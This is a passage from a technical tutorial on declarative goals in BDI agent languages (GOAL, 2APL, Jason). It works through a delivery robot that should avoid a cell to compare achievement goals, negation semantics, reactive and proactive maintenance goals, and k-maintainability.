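| d | no | no | yes |
| ¬p | yes | **no** | yes |
| d ∧ ¬p | no | no | yes |

When the robot reaches D, the conjunction becomes true and the robot drops the goal as achieved. The robot can't be in D and B at once, so for this robot d ∧ ¬p is equivalent to d.

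When the second condition is independent of the first, the conjunction does restrict the robot, but only in its final state. Suppose the robot should deliver the parcel without setting off an alarm, and the programmer writes "be in D and the alarm is off". The robot cannot finish while the alarm is ringing, but it can still set the alarm off on the way and switch it off before it arrives.

The goal "d and ¬p" requires d and ¬p to be true at the same moment, but one such moment is enough. It is easy to mistake this for avoiding p, because a conjunctive goal is stronger than two separate goals. Hindriks (2009) explains the difference with toy blocks in *Programming Rational Agents in GOAL*. If "a is on b" and "b is on c" are separate goals, the agent can achieve both without them ever being true together, by putting a on b, taking it off again, and then putting b on c. If they are written as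 one conjunctive goal, both must be true at the same moment.

Protection along the way has to come from the agent's action rules, as the blocks agent shows. It never moves a block that is already in position because its two action rules only ever propose moving a misplaced block. Its conjunctive goal remains in the goal base until every part of it holds, but with different rules and the same goal, the agent could dismantle a finished tower and rebuild it. Similarly, the delivery robot could have d ∧ ¬p in its goal base the whole time it is driving through B.

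### "Not believed" and "believed false"

In the third run, everything depended on what ¬p means in a belief base. Jason has a separate notation for each of the two meanings. `not at(b)` means that the agent does not believe it is in B, and `~at(b)` means that it believes it is not in B:

| The belief base contains | `not at(b)` | `~at(b)` |
|---|---|---|
| `at(b)` | no | no |
| `~at(b)` | yes | yes |
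| neither | **yes** | **no** |

Logic programmers call the `not` form default negation. Alferes, Pereira and Przymusinski, in *Strong and Explicit Negation in Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Logic Programming*, describe it as something one assumes when there is not enough evidence to the contrary. This is convenient for a database of flights, where a missing entry means that there is no such flight, but riskier for an agent with sensors. Hindriks defines a block as clear when the agent cannot derive that anything is on top of it, which he says is correct only if the agent's beliefs give the complete state of the blocks. Similarly, the robot's beliefs must include `at(b)` whenever it is in B, and they will not if its sensor is dead.

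Not every language lets a programmer write ¬p as a goal. The 2002 version of GOAL does, and adopt(¬p) is one of its examples. The grammar of the later, implemented version allows only positive statements joined by "and", both in the initial goal base and in the adopt action. 2APL has the same restriction, according to the grammar in *Syntax and Operational Semantics of 2APL* (Dastani, 2014).

| Language | Can a goal be negated? |
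|---|---|
| GOAL as defined in 2002 | yes, any consistent formula |
| GOAL as implemented in 2009 | no, only positive statements |
| 2APL | no, only positive statements without variables |
| the formal language in *Dynamics of Declarative Goals in Agent Programming* | yes, goals come from a propositional language with negation |
| CAN and CANPLAN2 | yes, as in "not hungry" |
| AgentSpeak | no, a goal is a predicate |
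| Jason | yes, with strong negation: `!~at(b)` |

The question does not arise in Marbel, GOAL's successor, because Marbel "does not support goals" (Hindriks, 2022, *Programming Marbel Agents*). Programmers instead set a target for the agent by other means, such as a parameter of a program module.

The ban on negated goals is easy to get around. Dastani has a cleaning agent that should rid a grid of bombs. Its goal is the positive statement `clean(blockWorld)`, which a rule in the belief base defines through two negations:

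```
clean(blockWorld) :- not bomb(X,Y), not carry(bomb).
```

The second condition matters because the agent deletes its record of a bomb after picking it up. Without that condition, the world would count as clean while the agent was still carrying the last bomb.

The delivery robot could likewise have the goal `outside_b`, defined by `outside_b :- not at(b)`. Because `not` is default negation here, a robot with no belief about its location would drop the goal at once, as in the closed-world version of the third run. A safer definition of `outside_b` is "the robot is at some cell X, and X is not B", which requires the robot to have a belief about its location before the goal counts as achieved. Neither definition prevents the failure in the first run, since `at(a)` satisfies both.

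### Achieving the goal by changing a belief

Even with careful negation, the agent tests its goals against its beliefs. It can therefore achieve ¬p without moving.

The 2002 version of GOAL includes the actions ins(φ), which adds φ to the belief base, and del(φ), which removes it. Under its semantics, the robot in B with the goal ¬p deletes the goal as achieved if it drives out and updates its beliefs, but also if it stays in B and revises its beliefs so that they entail ¬p. No sensible programmer would write the second case on purpose, but an ordinary error-handling rule can cause it.

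Dastani's bomb agent has such a rule. When an attempt to pick up a bomb fails, the agent reads its own position, deletes the belief that there is a bomb there, and abandons the rest of the plan. The programmer presumably assumed that the bomb was already gone. But if the gripper merely slipped and this was the last bomb on record, the agent will believe that the world is clean. The interpreter then removes the goal `clean(blockWorld)` as reached, even though the bomb is still there.

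Maintenance goals have the same weakness. In the framework of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, the agent activates a reactive maintenance goal when it believes the condition is false, and suspends it when it believes the condition is true again. Both tests use the belief base. Under the closed-world reading, a robot with the maintenance goal ¬p and a dead sensor can stay in B with the goal suspended. Under the explicit reading, a robot with no belief about its location believes neither p nor ¬p, so a suspended maintenance goal stays suspended. In this one respect the maintenance goal does worse than the achievement goal, which at least made the robot look for the floor marker.

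The maintenance goal works better when the sensor recovers. Unlike the achievement goal, it is still in the goal base, so the robot can react once it believes `at(b)`.

The choice of which condition to sense also matters. In the maintenance-goal pattern of Hübner and colleagues, the program contains a positive belief g, and the agent acts when it loses that belief, for instance after failing to perceive g in some cycle. If the robot's sensor reports "outside B" directly, g can be that report. If the sensor fails, the robot then loses the belief and tries to restore it. With `not at(b)` as the condition, the condition still holds when the sensor fails, so the robot detects no problem. The pattern can miss a violation at the start, because it assumes g until the agent's perceptions correct it.

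### Adopting the goal again after each drop

If the robot drops *avoid* too early, the programmer could have it adopt the goal again each time. Under the same rules, the robot in A would then repeatedly adopt, activate and drop *avoid* without generating a plan for it, because ¬p holds there. Meanwhile, it could still pursue *deliver*, choose the short route and enter B. Only then would the next copy of *avoid* lead to a plan, and the robot would leave B.

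If the robot always manages to leave, the run satisfies □◇¬p, which means that at every moment, p is false now or later. This is much weaker than □¬p. A robot that goes through B on every delivery satisfies □◇¬p, and so does one that is in B most of the time and leaves occasionally. The repair thus turns the achievement goal into an indirect way of restoring ¬p after it has failed, which is what a reactive maintenance goal is for.

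The loop is wasteful, and the programmer can get the same result by having the agent adopt the goal only when there is something to do. The bomb agent already works like this. Its program starts with the goal `clean(blockWorld)` but no bombs on record, so the agent believes the world is clean, and the interpreter should remove the goal. When a second agent, Sally, reports a bomb, the cleaning agent records it and, if it knew of no other bomb, adopts the goal again. If it already knew of one, the goal is still in its goal base. The agent has to record the bomb before adopting the goal, because an agent can adopt a goal in 2APL only if it doesn't already believe the goal has been achieved.

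This design works well for cleaning up, because the agent doesn't cause the bombs to appear and its task is to remove them. It is much less suitable for the delivery robot, because the robot itself makes p true and adopts the goal only afterwards.

In GOAL, the agent can also re-adopt ¬p too late for the goal to have any effect. Suppose the program contains an action, always permitted by its condition, to adopt ¬p. GOAL's fairness assumption guarantees that the agent schedules every action infinitely often, but the agent skips adopt(¬p) if it already believes ¬p. The adoption can therefore succeed only if the agent schedules it while the robot is in B. If the robot enters and leaves B in two consecutive moves, the agent may schedule the adoption before or after the visit every time. The agent could then run forever, visiting B on every delivery, without ever having the goal of being outside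 it.

### Making the goal unachievable

A different repair might be to make an avoidance goal work like `patrol`, the goal of Hübner and colleagues' museum robot. The robot keeps this goal all night because it never comes to believe `patrol`.

The condition ¬p won't do for this, since it is true almost everywhere on the map. The programmer has to replace it with a name that the robot never believes, such as `keep_out`. Let the belief `delivering` be the motivation, as `night` is for the patrol, and let the programmer supply one plan, which takes the robot out of B. Applying the patterns from the museum example gives this program:

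```
+!keep_out   : keep_out <- true.
+!keep_out   : at(b)    <- move(a); ?keep_out.
+!keep_out   : true     <- !keep_out.
-!keep_out   : true     <- !keep_out.
+keep_out    : true     <- .dropGoal(keep_out, true).
-delivering  : true     <- .dropGoal(keep_out, true).
```

The first and fifth lines never apply, because the robot never believes `keep_out`. In A, only the third line applies, and it posts the goal again. This solves the problem of dropping, since the robot keeps the goal for as long as it is delivering.

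It still doesn't keep the robot out of B, because the delivery plan is a separate intention and nothing in the six lines stops it from executing `move(b)`. Once the robot is in B, the outcome depends on which intention the interpreter runs next. If it runs the delivery plan, the robot moves on to D, and `keep_out` has had no effect. If it runs the second line of the program, the robot reverses into A. The delivery plan's next step, `move(d)`, then fails because the robot is no longer in B. If the robot retries the delivery, it may keep driving into B and reversing out, possibly for a long time.

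Patrolling is an activity that the robot performs by running the plan for `patrol` repeatedly. Avoiding B mostly consists of not doing certain things, and repeating a plan cannot achieve that. The programmer could add a condition that makes the delivery plan inapplicable when it leads through B, much as the museum program makes the patrol plan applicable only while the battery is charged. The robot would then stay out of B, but it would do so even without the goal `keep_out`. The programmer would also have to add the condition to every other plan that might take the robot there.

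Another problem with the device is that `keep_out` does not describe a state of the world. Only the plan that the programmer wrote links it to B. An agent that plans from a description of the desired state would have no such description to use.

Finally, when the delivery is over and the robot loses the belief `delivering`, the last line ends the goal as a success. Hübner and colleagues observe that with this combination of patterns, if the attempt ends, it ends in success. That is reasonable for a night patrol, where the robot only had to keep going until dawn. But with `keep_out`, the robot reports success even if it has driven through B.

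## How does a reactive maintenance goal work?

A programmer who makes an agent adopt an achievement goal again each time its condition fails is building a reactive maintenance goal by hand. van Riemsdijk and colleagues define such a goal with two instructions, both in the list that applies when the goal has no plan:

$$M(\varphi) \equiv g(\{\},\ \{\langle \varphi, \text{SUSPEND}\rangle,\ \langle \neg\varphi, \text{ACTIVATE}\rangle\})$$

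The agent suspends the goal when it believes φ and activates it when it believes ¬φ. Neither list contains a DROP instruction, so the goal stays in the goal base as long as the agent runs.

Suppose the robot has M(d) instead of the achievement goal to be in D, and someone pushes it from D back to C:

| Step | Beliefs | M(d) before the step | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at(d) | suspended, no plan | none; then someone pushes the robot to C |
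| 2 | **at(c)** | suspended, no plan | activate M(d), since ¬d holds |
| 3 | **at(c)** | active, no plan | generate the plan `move(e); move(d)` |
| 4 | **at(c)** | active, with plan | `move(e)` |
| 5 | **at(e)** | active, with plan | `move(d)` |
| 6 | at(d) | active, no plan | suspend M(d), since d holds |

After step 6 the goal is back in its starting state, ready for the next push. If the plan had ended somewhere other than D, the agent would have generated another plan, because only ⟨d, SUSPEND⟩ can block plan generation and its condition would have been false.

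The first list in M(φ) is empty, so the agent tests neither condition while a plan is running. This is useful when φ becomes true again before the plan is finished. For example, φ might be "the charge is above 20%" and a robot's plan might be "drive to the charger and charge fully". φ is true again after a minute on the charger, but the robot completes the plan. If it tested φ during the plan, it could suspend the goal at 21%, drive off, and have to return to the charger soon afterwards.

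If the agent believes neither φ nor ¬φ, neither instruction applies, so the goal remains suspended or active, whichever it was before. This is why the goal stayed suspended for the robot whose sensor had never worked. If the goal is active, the agent generates one plan after another until it believes φ.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues formalise only one kind of maintenance goal, M(φ). They write that ideally the agent would prevent φ from becoming false, which could mean refraining from certain actions as well as taking others. Their conditions do not easily express this, because it requires more advanced reasoning. Each condition can activate, suspend or drop only the goal it belongs to, and when the agent executes a step of a plan, it checks the conditions of that plan's own goal. M(¬p) therefore cannot stop the delivery goal's plan from executing `move(b)`.

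### What the formula allows

van Riemsdijk and colleagues give the reactive maintenance goal the formula □(¬φ → ◇φ): at every time, if φ is false, then φ is true at some later time. It looks more specific than □◇φ, the formula that a robot satisfies by repeatedly adopting and achieving φ, but the two are equivalent:

1. ¬φ → ◇φ is the same as φ ∨ ◇φ, which is the same as ◇φ, since "at some time from now on" includes now.
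2. Putting □ in front of both sides gives □(¬φ → ◇φ) ≡ □◇φ.

The formula therefore permits any number of violations of any length, provided that each one ends. For example, a robot could stay in B for one time step, then two, then four, doubling each time, and leave for one step after each stay. It would satisfy □◇¬p, although the share of its time spent outside B would shrink towards zero.

Watching a robot for a finite time also cannot show that it violates □◇¬p. However long the robot has been in B, it could still leave, so any finite stretch of behaviour can be extended to a trace that satisfies the formula. If the trace itself ends, the formula is definitely true or false, but it requires only that the robot finish outside B, which is even weaker. This is because ◇¬p is true at the last position only if ¬p is true there, and if ¬p is true there, ◇¬p is also true at every earlier position.

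### Staying out of B with M(¬p)

The robot now has two goals, *deliver* = A(d, false) and *stay-out* = M(¬p). It starts in A, and the map again lets it reverse from B into A. Both goals are in the goal base, *deliver* is already active, and *stay-out* is suspended because ¬p holds.

| Step | Beliefs | *stay-out* | *deliver* | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at(a) | suspended | active, no plan | generate the plan `move(b); move(d)` for *deliver* |
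| 2 | at(a) | suspended | active, with plan | `move(b)` |
| 3 | **at(b)** | suspended | active, `move(d)` left | activate *stay-out* |
| 4 | **at(b)** | active, no plan | active, `move(d)` left | generate the plan `move(a)` for *stay-out* |
| 5 | **at(b)** | active, with plan | active, `move(d)` left | `move(a)` |
| 6 | at(a) | active, no plan | active, `move(d)` left | suspend *stay-out*, since ¬p holds |
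| 7 | at(a) | suspended | active, `move(d)` left | discard the plan for *deliver*, since the robot cannot reach D from A in one move |

After step 7 the robot is in the same situation as before step 1. If its planner returns the short route again, the robot drives into B again, and this can repeat forever. The parcel would then never arrive, but the trace A, B, A, B, … satisfies □◇¬p, so the maintenance goal is a complete success according to the formula.

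The robot enters B in step 2, before *stay-out* has had any effect. Unlike the achievement goal ¬p, *stay-out* is still in the goal base when the robot chooses its route. But it doesn't affect the choice, because it is suspended and has no plan that the new plan could interfere with.

The same rules allow other runs. The plan for *stay-out* could be `move(d)`, which takes the robot out of B and delivers the parcel at the same time. Or the agent could work on *deliver* in step 3 instead of activating *stay-out*, since the rules don't give a violated maintenance goal priority over the next step of another goal's plan. The robot would then drive straight through B. The trace would satisfy □◇¬p even though *stay-out* remained suspended throughout and had no effect on the robot's actions.

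### When p cannot be undone

Suppose that B is a pit that the robot can't leave once it falls in. M(¬p) is then useless, because the goal becomes active only after the robot has fallen in, when any plan to leave will fail. The robot still keeps making such plans for as long as it runs, because van Riemsdijk and colleagues assume that the planning function always returns some plan, and M(φ) has neither a failure condition nor a DROP instruction.

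The formula, however, becomes much stronger if p stays true once it is true, as with a pit the robot cannot leave. In that case ◇¬p is false from the moment the robot falls in, so the robot can satisfy □◇¬p only by never falling in, and □◇¬p is equivalent to □¬p. The formula therefore requires avoidance in exactly the case where a goal that acts after the failure cannot provide it. When the robot can always get out again, the goal can get it out, but the formula requires very little.

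### Setting a limit on recovery

In *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Constructing k-Maintainable Policies*, Baral and Eiter (2004) object that if an agent has to keep a room clean, the goal □◇clean does not limit how long the room may stay dirty.

*Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (Baral, Eiter and colleagues, 2008) also develops the opposite objection at length. In its example, an agent should keep a customer service department's inbox empty. It answers messages as fast as it can, but new ones arrive faster, so the inbox is never empty. The run violates □◇empty, though one would hardly say that the agent had failed to do its job. An agent that ignored its messages could produce the same trace. The formula can't distinguish the two agents because a trace doesn't record whether the agent or its environment caused each change.

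Their alternative is **k-maintainability**. Roughly, an agent k-maintains a condition if it restores the condition within k steps whenever the environment leaves it alone for that long. The exact definition uses four things:

- a *control*, which assigns an action to some or all of the states the agent can be in;
- the *exogenous actions*, which are changes that the environment may make in each state;
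- a set of *desired states*, in which the condition holds;
- the *closure*, which is every state that can arise from the starting states through the control and the exogenous actions together.

The control k-maintains the desired states if following it from any state in the closure reaches a desired state within k steps, provided no exogenous action occurs during those steps. If an exogenous action interrupts a recovery, the resulting state is also in the closure, so the same guarantee applies from there.

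Baral and colleagues give an example with two buffers, each with room for three objects. The environment puts objects into the first buffer, which the agent should keep empty. In each step, the agent can either move an object from the first buffer to the second or process an object in the second, which removes it. If an object arrives at every opportunity, the agent never empties the first buffer, even though it works at every turn, so no control can achieve □◇empty. If arrivals stop, the agent needs at most three processing steps and three moves to empty the first buffer, the worst case being when both buffers are full. The first buffer is therefore 6-maintainable. Emptying both buffers takes three more processing steps, for a total of nine.

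To put this into temporal logic one has to add the missing information to the states. Let *interfered* be true in a state that an exogenous action brought about, and let Step_k(ψ) mean that ψ is true now or within the next k states. Baral and colleagues then write the guarantee as

□ Step_k(interfered ∨ φ).

As printed, the formula is slightly more lenient than their definition. Suppose the environment moves the agent to a state from which it needs two steps to recover. For k = 1, the control fails the definition but satisfies the formula, because the state right after the disturbance counts as interfered, and only one step remains from the next state. Anyone who uses the formula as a specification should allow for the extra step.

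If the environment never interferes, the formula reduces to □ Step_k(φ), which means φ is never false for more than k states in a row. The robot whose visits to B keep doubling in length violates this for every k, though it satisfies □◇¬p.

The definition works less well for the delivery robot. A control that drives from A to B and from B to D 1-maintains "outside B", because it needs one step to leave B. A control that goes back and forth between A and B forever also 1-maintains "outside B". The bound limits how long each visit to B lasts, but not how many visits there are, even when the agent itself causes all of them.

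Only k = 0 rules out both controls, because it allows no steps for recovery, so every state in the closure must be a desired one. The detour through C and E meets this condition. For a given control, 0-maintaining "outside B" is therefore the same as guaranteeing □¬p. k = 0 is also the only value that could help with the pit, because the robot can't get out once it is inside. Baral and colleagues describe a small system of this kind, in which an exogenous action can push the agent onto a path to a dead end, and no control maintains the desired state for any k.

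Baral and Eiter's algorithm finds the control automatically. For each state, it works out how many steps the agent needs to reach a desired state by its own actions, and it excludes states from which an exogenous action could lead somewhere unrecoverable. In each remaining undesired state, the control picks an action that brings the agent closer to a desired one. The algorithm takes polynomial time if the input lists all the states, and linear time if k has a fixed bound. If variables describe the states instead, the problem is complete for exponential time, because a few dozen yes-or-no variables can describe billions of states. One can also use the notion to test an existing control, as Saribatur, Baral and Eiter do in *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments* for policies that commit the agent to several actions at a time.

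But the algorithm doesn't define the control in the desired states, where there is nothing to restore. For "outside B", it would produce a robot that stands in A and leaves B if someone pushes it in. This robot never drives into B on its own, but it also never delivers anything. If a separate delivery plan moves the robot, the guarantee applies to the result only if those moves count as interference. The definition separates the agent from its environment, but M(¬p) also needs protection from the agent's other goals.

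### The maintenance pattern in Jason

Jason has no goal base in which to keep M(φ), so Hübner and colleagues express a maintenance goal as a plan pattern, MG. Here g is the condition to maintain, P is the set of plans the programmer has written for restoring it, and F is one of their patterns for achievement goals:

```
g.
-g : true <- !g.
F(P)
```

The first line is the agent's initial belief that g holds. The second line is a plan that makes the agent adopt the achievement goal `!g` to restore g when that belief is deleted. The last line stands for the plans that restore g, after the programmer has applied F to them. F would normally be blind commitment (BCG), so that the agent keeps trying until g holds again.

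Their example is the museum robot's battery. With shorter names, and with the belief `charged` as g, the program is:

```
+level(B) : B < 0.2 <- -charged.
+level(B) : B = 1.0 <- +charged.

{ begin mg("charged", bcg("charged")) }
+!charged : not at(supply) <- go(supply).
+!charged : at(supply)     <- plug_in.
{ end }
```

The first two lines connect the belief to the sensor. The `begin` and `end` lines tell Jason to apply the pattern to the plans between them. When the charge falls to 0.19, the program runs like this, assuming the usual version of BCG, which includes backtracking:

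1. The new reading triggers the first plan, which deletes `charged`.
2. The deletion triggers the plan from the MG pattern, which adopts `!charged`.
3. The robot is not at the power supply, so it drives there. The pattern has added the test `?charged` to the end of this plan, and the test fails, because driving does not charge a battery.
4. The failure makes the robot try the goal again. It is now at the power supply, so it plugs itself in.
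5. When the reading is 1.0, the second line of the program adds `charged`, and the pattern ends the recovery goal as a success.

The recovery depends on the failure in step 3. Without the backtracking plan, the robot might drive to the power supply and never plug itself in.

Between 0.2 and 1.0 neither of the first two lines applies, so the belief keeps its last value. At 0.5 a robot on patrol believes that its battery is charged, and a robot on the charger believes that it isn't. Like the empty first list in M(φ), the two thresholds stop the robot from leaving the charger too early. But an upper threshold of 1.0 would keep the robot on the charger for good if a worn battery or a badly calibrated sensor kept the reading from ever passing 0.99.

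A reactive goal is good enough here because of the lower threshold. A completely empty battery is like the pit, since the robot could no longer drive to the power supply. The programmer avoids this by having the robot maintain a stricter condition, which fails while the robot still has enough charge to restore it. This works because charge runs down gradually. The delivery robot, by contrast, enters B in a single move, and a one-cell safety margin around B would exclude A, where it starts.

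Hübner and colleagues also use `charged` to hold back the robot's other tasks. Besides making it the context of the patrol plan, they add two plans for cleaning:

```
+charged : true <- .suspend(clean(X,Y)).
-charged : true <- .resume(clean(X,Y)).
```

According to their explanation, these suspend cleaning while the robot is pursuing the battery goal. As printed, they do the reverse: the robot stops cleaning when the battery becomes charged and resumes when it runs low. Swapping the two triggers would correct this. Even when it works, this suspend-and-resume mechanism doesn't get the delivery robot out of its loop. If the robot suspended its delivery while in B and reversed into A, ¬p would hold again, the delivery would resume, and the robot could choose the short route as before.

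### Does perceiving p delete the belief "not p"?

To use the pattern for avoiding B, a programmer could take the strongly negated belief `~at(b)` as g:

```
~at(b).
-~at(b) : true <- !~at(b).
```

The second line applies only when the agent loses the belief `~at(b)`. Perceiving `at(b)` does not by itself remove that belief, because Jason allows an agent to believe both a statement and its strong negation. According to Jason's FAQ, it is entirely up to the user to prevent such contradictions or make use of them. A robot with only these two lines can therefore be in B, believe both `at(b)` and `~at(b)`, and never start the recovery.

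Whether the agent loses the belief `~at(b)` when it enters B depends on what the sensor reports. Lecture notes from the University of Liverpool describe Jason's percepts as logical literals, so the environment can supply `~at(b)` as well as `at(b)`. If the sensor reports `~at(b)` in every cycle outside B and stops inside, the agent can lose the belief because it no longer perceives `~at(b)`, and the pattern works. A sensor that reports only the robot's current cell never supplies `~at(b)` and so can't withdraw it.

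The safer solution is to do what the battery program does and manage the belief explicitly:

```
+at(b) : true     <- -~at(b).
+at(X) : X \== b  <- +~at(b).
```

The first line deletes `~at(b)` when the robot perceives that it is in B, and the deletion starts the recovery. The second restores the belief when the robot perceives that it is in another cell. Restoring it whenever `at(b)` disappears would be a mistake, because if a sensor failed inside B, the robot would then believe that it had left.

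These lines make the robot reliably notice a violation, but it has already entered B by then. Hübner and colleagues say that a realistic program would also need plans for preventing the failure, and they present the pattern as a way to make sure the agent acts appropriately once something has gone wrong.

### Checking programs with reactive maintenance goals

*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) notes that almost all BDI platforms of the time, including JACK, Jason and Jadex, supported only the reactive version of maintenance goals. It also says that one advantage of this version is that programs are easier to check. The paper's logic, BDI-ATLES, can express what a group of agents can guarantee when some of them act only on given plans and goals. Model checking takes a model of all the states and moves and automatically finds the states in which a given formula is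 true.

With achievement goals, this takes time exponential in the number of agents and the number of goals per agent. An agent drops each goal for good once it achieves it, so the procedure must track which goals remain. An agent with ten goals can be in the same state of the world with up to 1,024 different sets of remaining goals, depending on which states it has already visited.

In the version for reactive maintenance goals, a goal reappears whenever its condition fails. For example, a Mars robot that should keep its fuel above some level acts on that goal whenever the fuel drops too low. Model checking then takes only polynomial time in the size of the model and the formula. This is presumably because the current state alone determines which goals the agent must act on (those whose conditions are false), so the procedure doesn't have to remember the past. The model still lists every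 state, though, and can be very large for the same reason as in Baral and Eiter's problem. The logic also assumes that every agent observes the whole environment and that each plan consists of a single action.

The logic can express both the claim that the delivery robot can guarantee □¬p and the claim that □¬p holds whichever applicable plans the robot chooses. Suppose the robot starts in A with the maintenance goal d and has single-action plans for both the short route and the detour. The first claim is true because the robot could choose the detour, and the second is false because it could also choose the short route. Adding ¬p as a second reactive maintenance goal changes neither result. Since ¬p is true in A, the new goal is inactive there, and both routes remain open.

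## How can an agent act before the condition fails?

To keep the delivery robot out of B, a maintenance goal has to influence the robot while it is still in A. Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006), in *On proactivity and maintenance goals*, proposed maintenance goals that respond to predicted failures as well as actual ones. When the agent predicts that the condition will fail, it adopts a preventative goal meant to stop the failure. If the condition fails anyway, the agent adopts a recovery goal to restore it. Duff, Thangarajah and Harland (2014) extended this account in *Maintenance Goals in Intelligent Agents*.

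### The six arguments of a maintenance goal

Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2010), in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, turned the proposal into a construct with six arguments:

maintain(C, π, R, P, S, F)

*Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, 2015) illustrates the use of maintenance goals with a Mars rover that has to explore a rock and a canyon while keeping its battery charge at 30% or more.

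| Argument | Meaning | For the rover |
|---|---|---|
| C | the condition to maintain | the charge is at least 30% |
| π | the mechanism that predicts whether C will fail | an estimate of the charge that the remaining work will use |
| R | the recovery goal | PauseAndRecharge: stop driving and doing science until the solar cells have recharged the battery |
| P | the preventative goal | ConserveEnergy: drive more slowly, or give some science targets a lower priority |
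| S | the success condition, which ends the maintenance goal | the rover has explored the rock and the canyon |
| F | the failure condition, which also ends it | not given; it could be "the solar cells are broken" |

The agent adopts R when Bel ⊨ ¬C and P when Bel ⊨ π(¬C), where Bel is the belief base and π(¬C) means that the mechanism predicts C will be false. Both triggers can apply at once. A rover at 25% that expects to stay below 30% for another hour both believes and predicts ¬C. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2014), in *Maintenance Commitments and Goals*, restate the account of Duff and colleagues with a narrower trigger for P, Bel ⊨ C ∧ π(¬C), so the agent takes preventative action only while it believes C still holds.

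Thangarajah and colleagues require R and P to be achievement goals, which earlier work had not specified. The agent can therefore finish and drop either one as usual while the maintenance goal stays in the goal base. In Telang and colleagues' version, the maintenance goal is usually in a state called Monitoring. It becomes active when one of the triggers applies, and returns to Monitoring once C holds again or π no longer predicts that C will fail. If R or P fails, the agent retries it unless the designer has made that failure part of F.

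### Pausing to recharge or conserving energy

Suppose that the rover has finished with the rock and has 46% of its charge left. These invented figures show what happens to the charge in the canyon:

| | Now | After the drive to the canyon | After the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed, all targets | 46% | 38% | **26%** |
| Slower driving, fewer targets | 46% | 41% | 32% |

Without prediction, the rover sets off at normal speed. Partway through the survey its charge falls below 30%, so it adopts PauseAndRecharge and waits for the sun. With prediction, it adopts ConserveEnergy before it sets off and its charge never falls below 30%, but it takes longer and does less science.

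ConserveEnergy only slows the loss of charge. If the rover had started at 33%, the slow drive alone would have taken it to 28%, and the only useful preventative goal would have been to recharge early. P and R can therefore lead to the same actions at different times.

"Conserve energy" also sounds more like an activity than a state. Since P has to be an achievement goal, the programmer needs to give it a success condition, such as "the remaining plans leave the charge at 30% or more".

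### What the agent predicts from

The designer supplies π, so the quality of the predictions depends on the designer, and the construct determines only how the agent responds to them. The goal is purely reactive if π never predicts a failure, but if π always predicts one, the agent keeps adopting P even when there is no danger.

The prediction can be simple arithmetic. In another example from the 2010 paper, a rescue robot has 30 minutes of battery life left and needs at least 15 minutes to get back to its search area. It decides to recharge first, which is sensible because the trip back from there would probably use up the other 15 minutes.

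Duff and colleagues base their predictions on the agent's goals and plans. A *goal-plan tree* lists the plans that could achieve a goal, the subgoals in each of those plans, the plans for those subgoals, and so on. *Summary information*, derived from the tree, briefly describes what pursuing the goal would change or use up, so the agent does not have to work through every plan for each prediction.

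Since the agent has not yet chosen among all these plans, the summary can often give only a range. The 2015 paper computes lower and upper bounds on resource use to estimate how far an agent has got with a goal, and it suggests using the same methods to predict when a resource will run short. Suppose the survey uses between 6 and 15 points of charge. A rover that reaches the canyon with 38% will finish with between 23% and 32%. The programmer has to choose which bound the rover goes by. With the upper bound, it takes preventative action even when the survey would have used little charge. With the lower bound, it does nothing and may end up below 30%.

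Neither bound covers work the rover doesn't yet know about. In the 2015 example, the rover has explored the rock and recharged once on the way. It expects that it will soon have to recharge again because of the canyon, so it may slow down. In the canyon it finds four priority targets, and "explore the canyon" becomes four conditions. The completed share of its success condition falls from half to a fifth, so a prediction based on the old conditions is probably too optimistic.

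How often the agent makes predictions matters too. *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes the method of Duff and colleagues as making an estimate before the agent pursues an achievement goal. If the rover would run low halfway to its next target, it recharges first. This takes little computation because the agent needs only one estimate per goal, but the estimate can be out of date once the rover is on its way. Telang and colleagues have the agent monitor the predicted condition continuously, which helps only if π uses the new information.

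A prediction based on the agent's own plans also misses failures with other causes. A dust storm that covers the solar cells isn't an effect of any plan in the tree, so the rover would notice only when its charge fell, and it would then need R.

### The delivery robot before it enters B

For the delivery robot, C is ¬p. R can be the goal to achieve ¬p, because the agent adopts it only when the robot is already in B.

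P is harder to choose, because the obvious candidate is again the goal to achieve ¬p, which the agent would drop at once in A, as it did with *avoid*. The narrower trigger makes this problem unavoidable. It requires C to hold when the agent adopts P, so a preventative goal with C as its success condition has always succeeded already.

P needs a success condition that is false in A. Let it be the goal to be in cell C, the first cell on the detour. (This is the cell on the map, not the condition C.) One possible run is:

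| Step | Beliefs | Plan for *deliver* | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at(a) | none | generate the plan `move(b); move(d)` for *deliver* |
| 2 | at(a) | `move(b); move(d)` | adopt P, since π predicts p after the next move |
| 3 | at(a) | `move(b); move(d)` | generate the plan `move(c)` for P |
| 4 | at(a) | `move(b); move(d)` | `move(c)` |
| 5 | at(c) | `move(b); move(d)` | drop P, since the robot is in cell C |
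| 6 | at(c) | `move(b); move(d)` | discard the plan for *deliver*, since the robot can't enter B from here |
| 7 | at(c) | none | generate the plan `move(e); move(d)` for *deliver* |

The robot delivers the parcel without entering B, which neither the achievement goal ¬p nor the reactive maintenance goal could ensure. But this run depends on the order of the steps. After step 3 the robot has two plans, and the construct does not give P priority. If the interpreter executes the next step of the delivery plan instead, the robot drives into B with P in its goal base. Thangarajah and colleagues treat each goal's life cycle separately and leave plan scheduling to future work.

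Wu and colleagues point out a related weakness in the method of Duff and colleagues, which assumes that preventive measures don't interact with the agent's other intentions. That assumption may be reasonable for an agent that frees memory while it keeps working, but the delivery robot can't go to B and cell C at the same time, so its preventative goal is bound to interfere with the delivery.

The prediction also has to come at the right time. Before step 1 the robot hasn't chosen a route, and only one of its two plans enters B. If π includes only effects that are certain, it doesn't predict the failure until step 2, when one move remains before it happens. If π also includes possible effects, the agent may adopt P even if it would have chosen the detour anyway.

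Sometimes the agent has no useful action left. Suppose the robot is in the dead end F. Any plan to reach D enters B, so π predicts p, and the robot can't get to cell C without entering B either. If it keeps retrying P, it may never deliver the parcel. If the designer included the failure of P in the failure condition, the maintenance goal ends, and the robot no longer has any goal that concerns B.

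### How much does prediction save?

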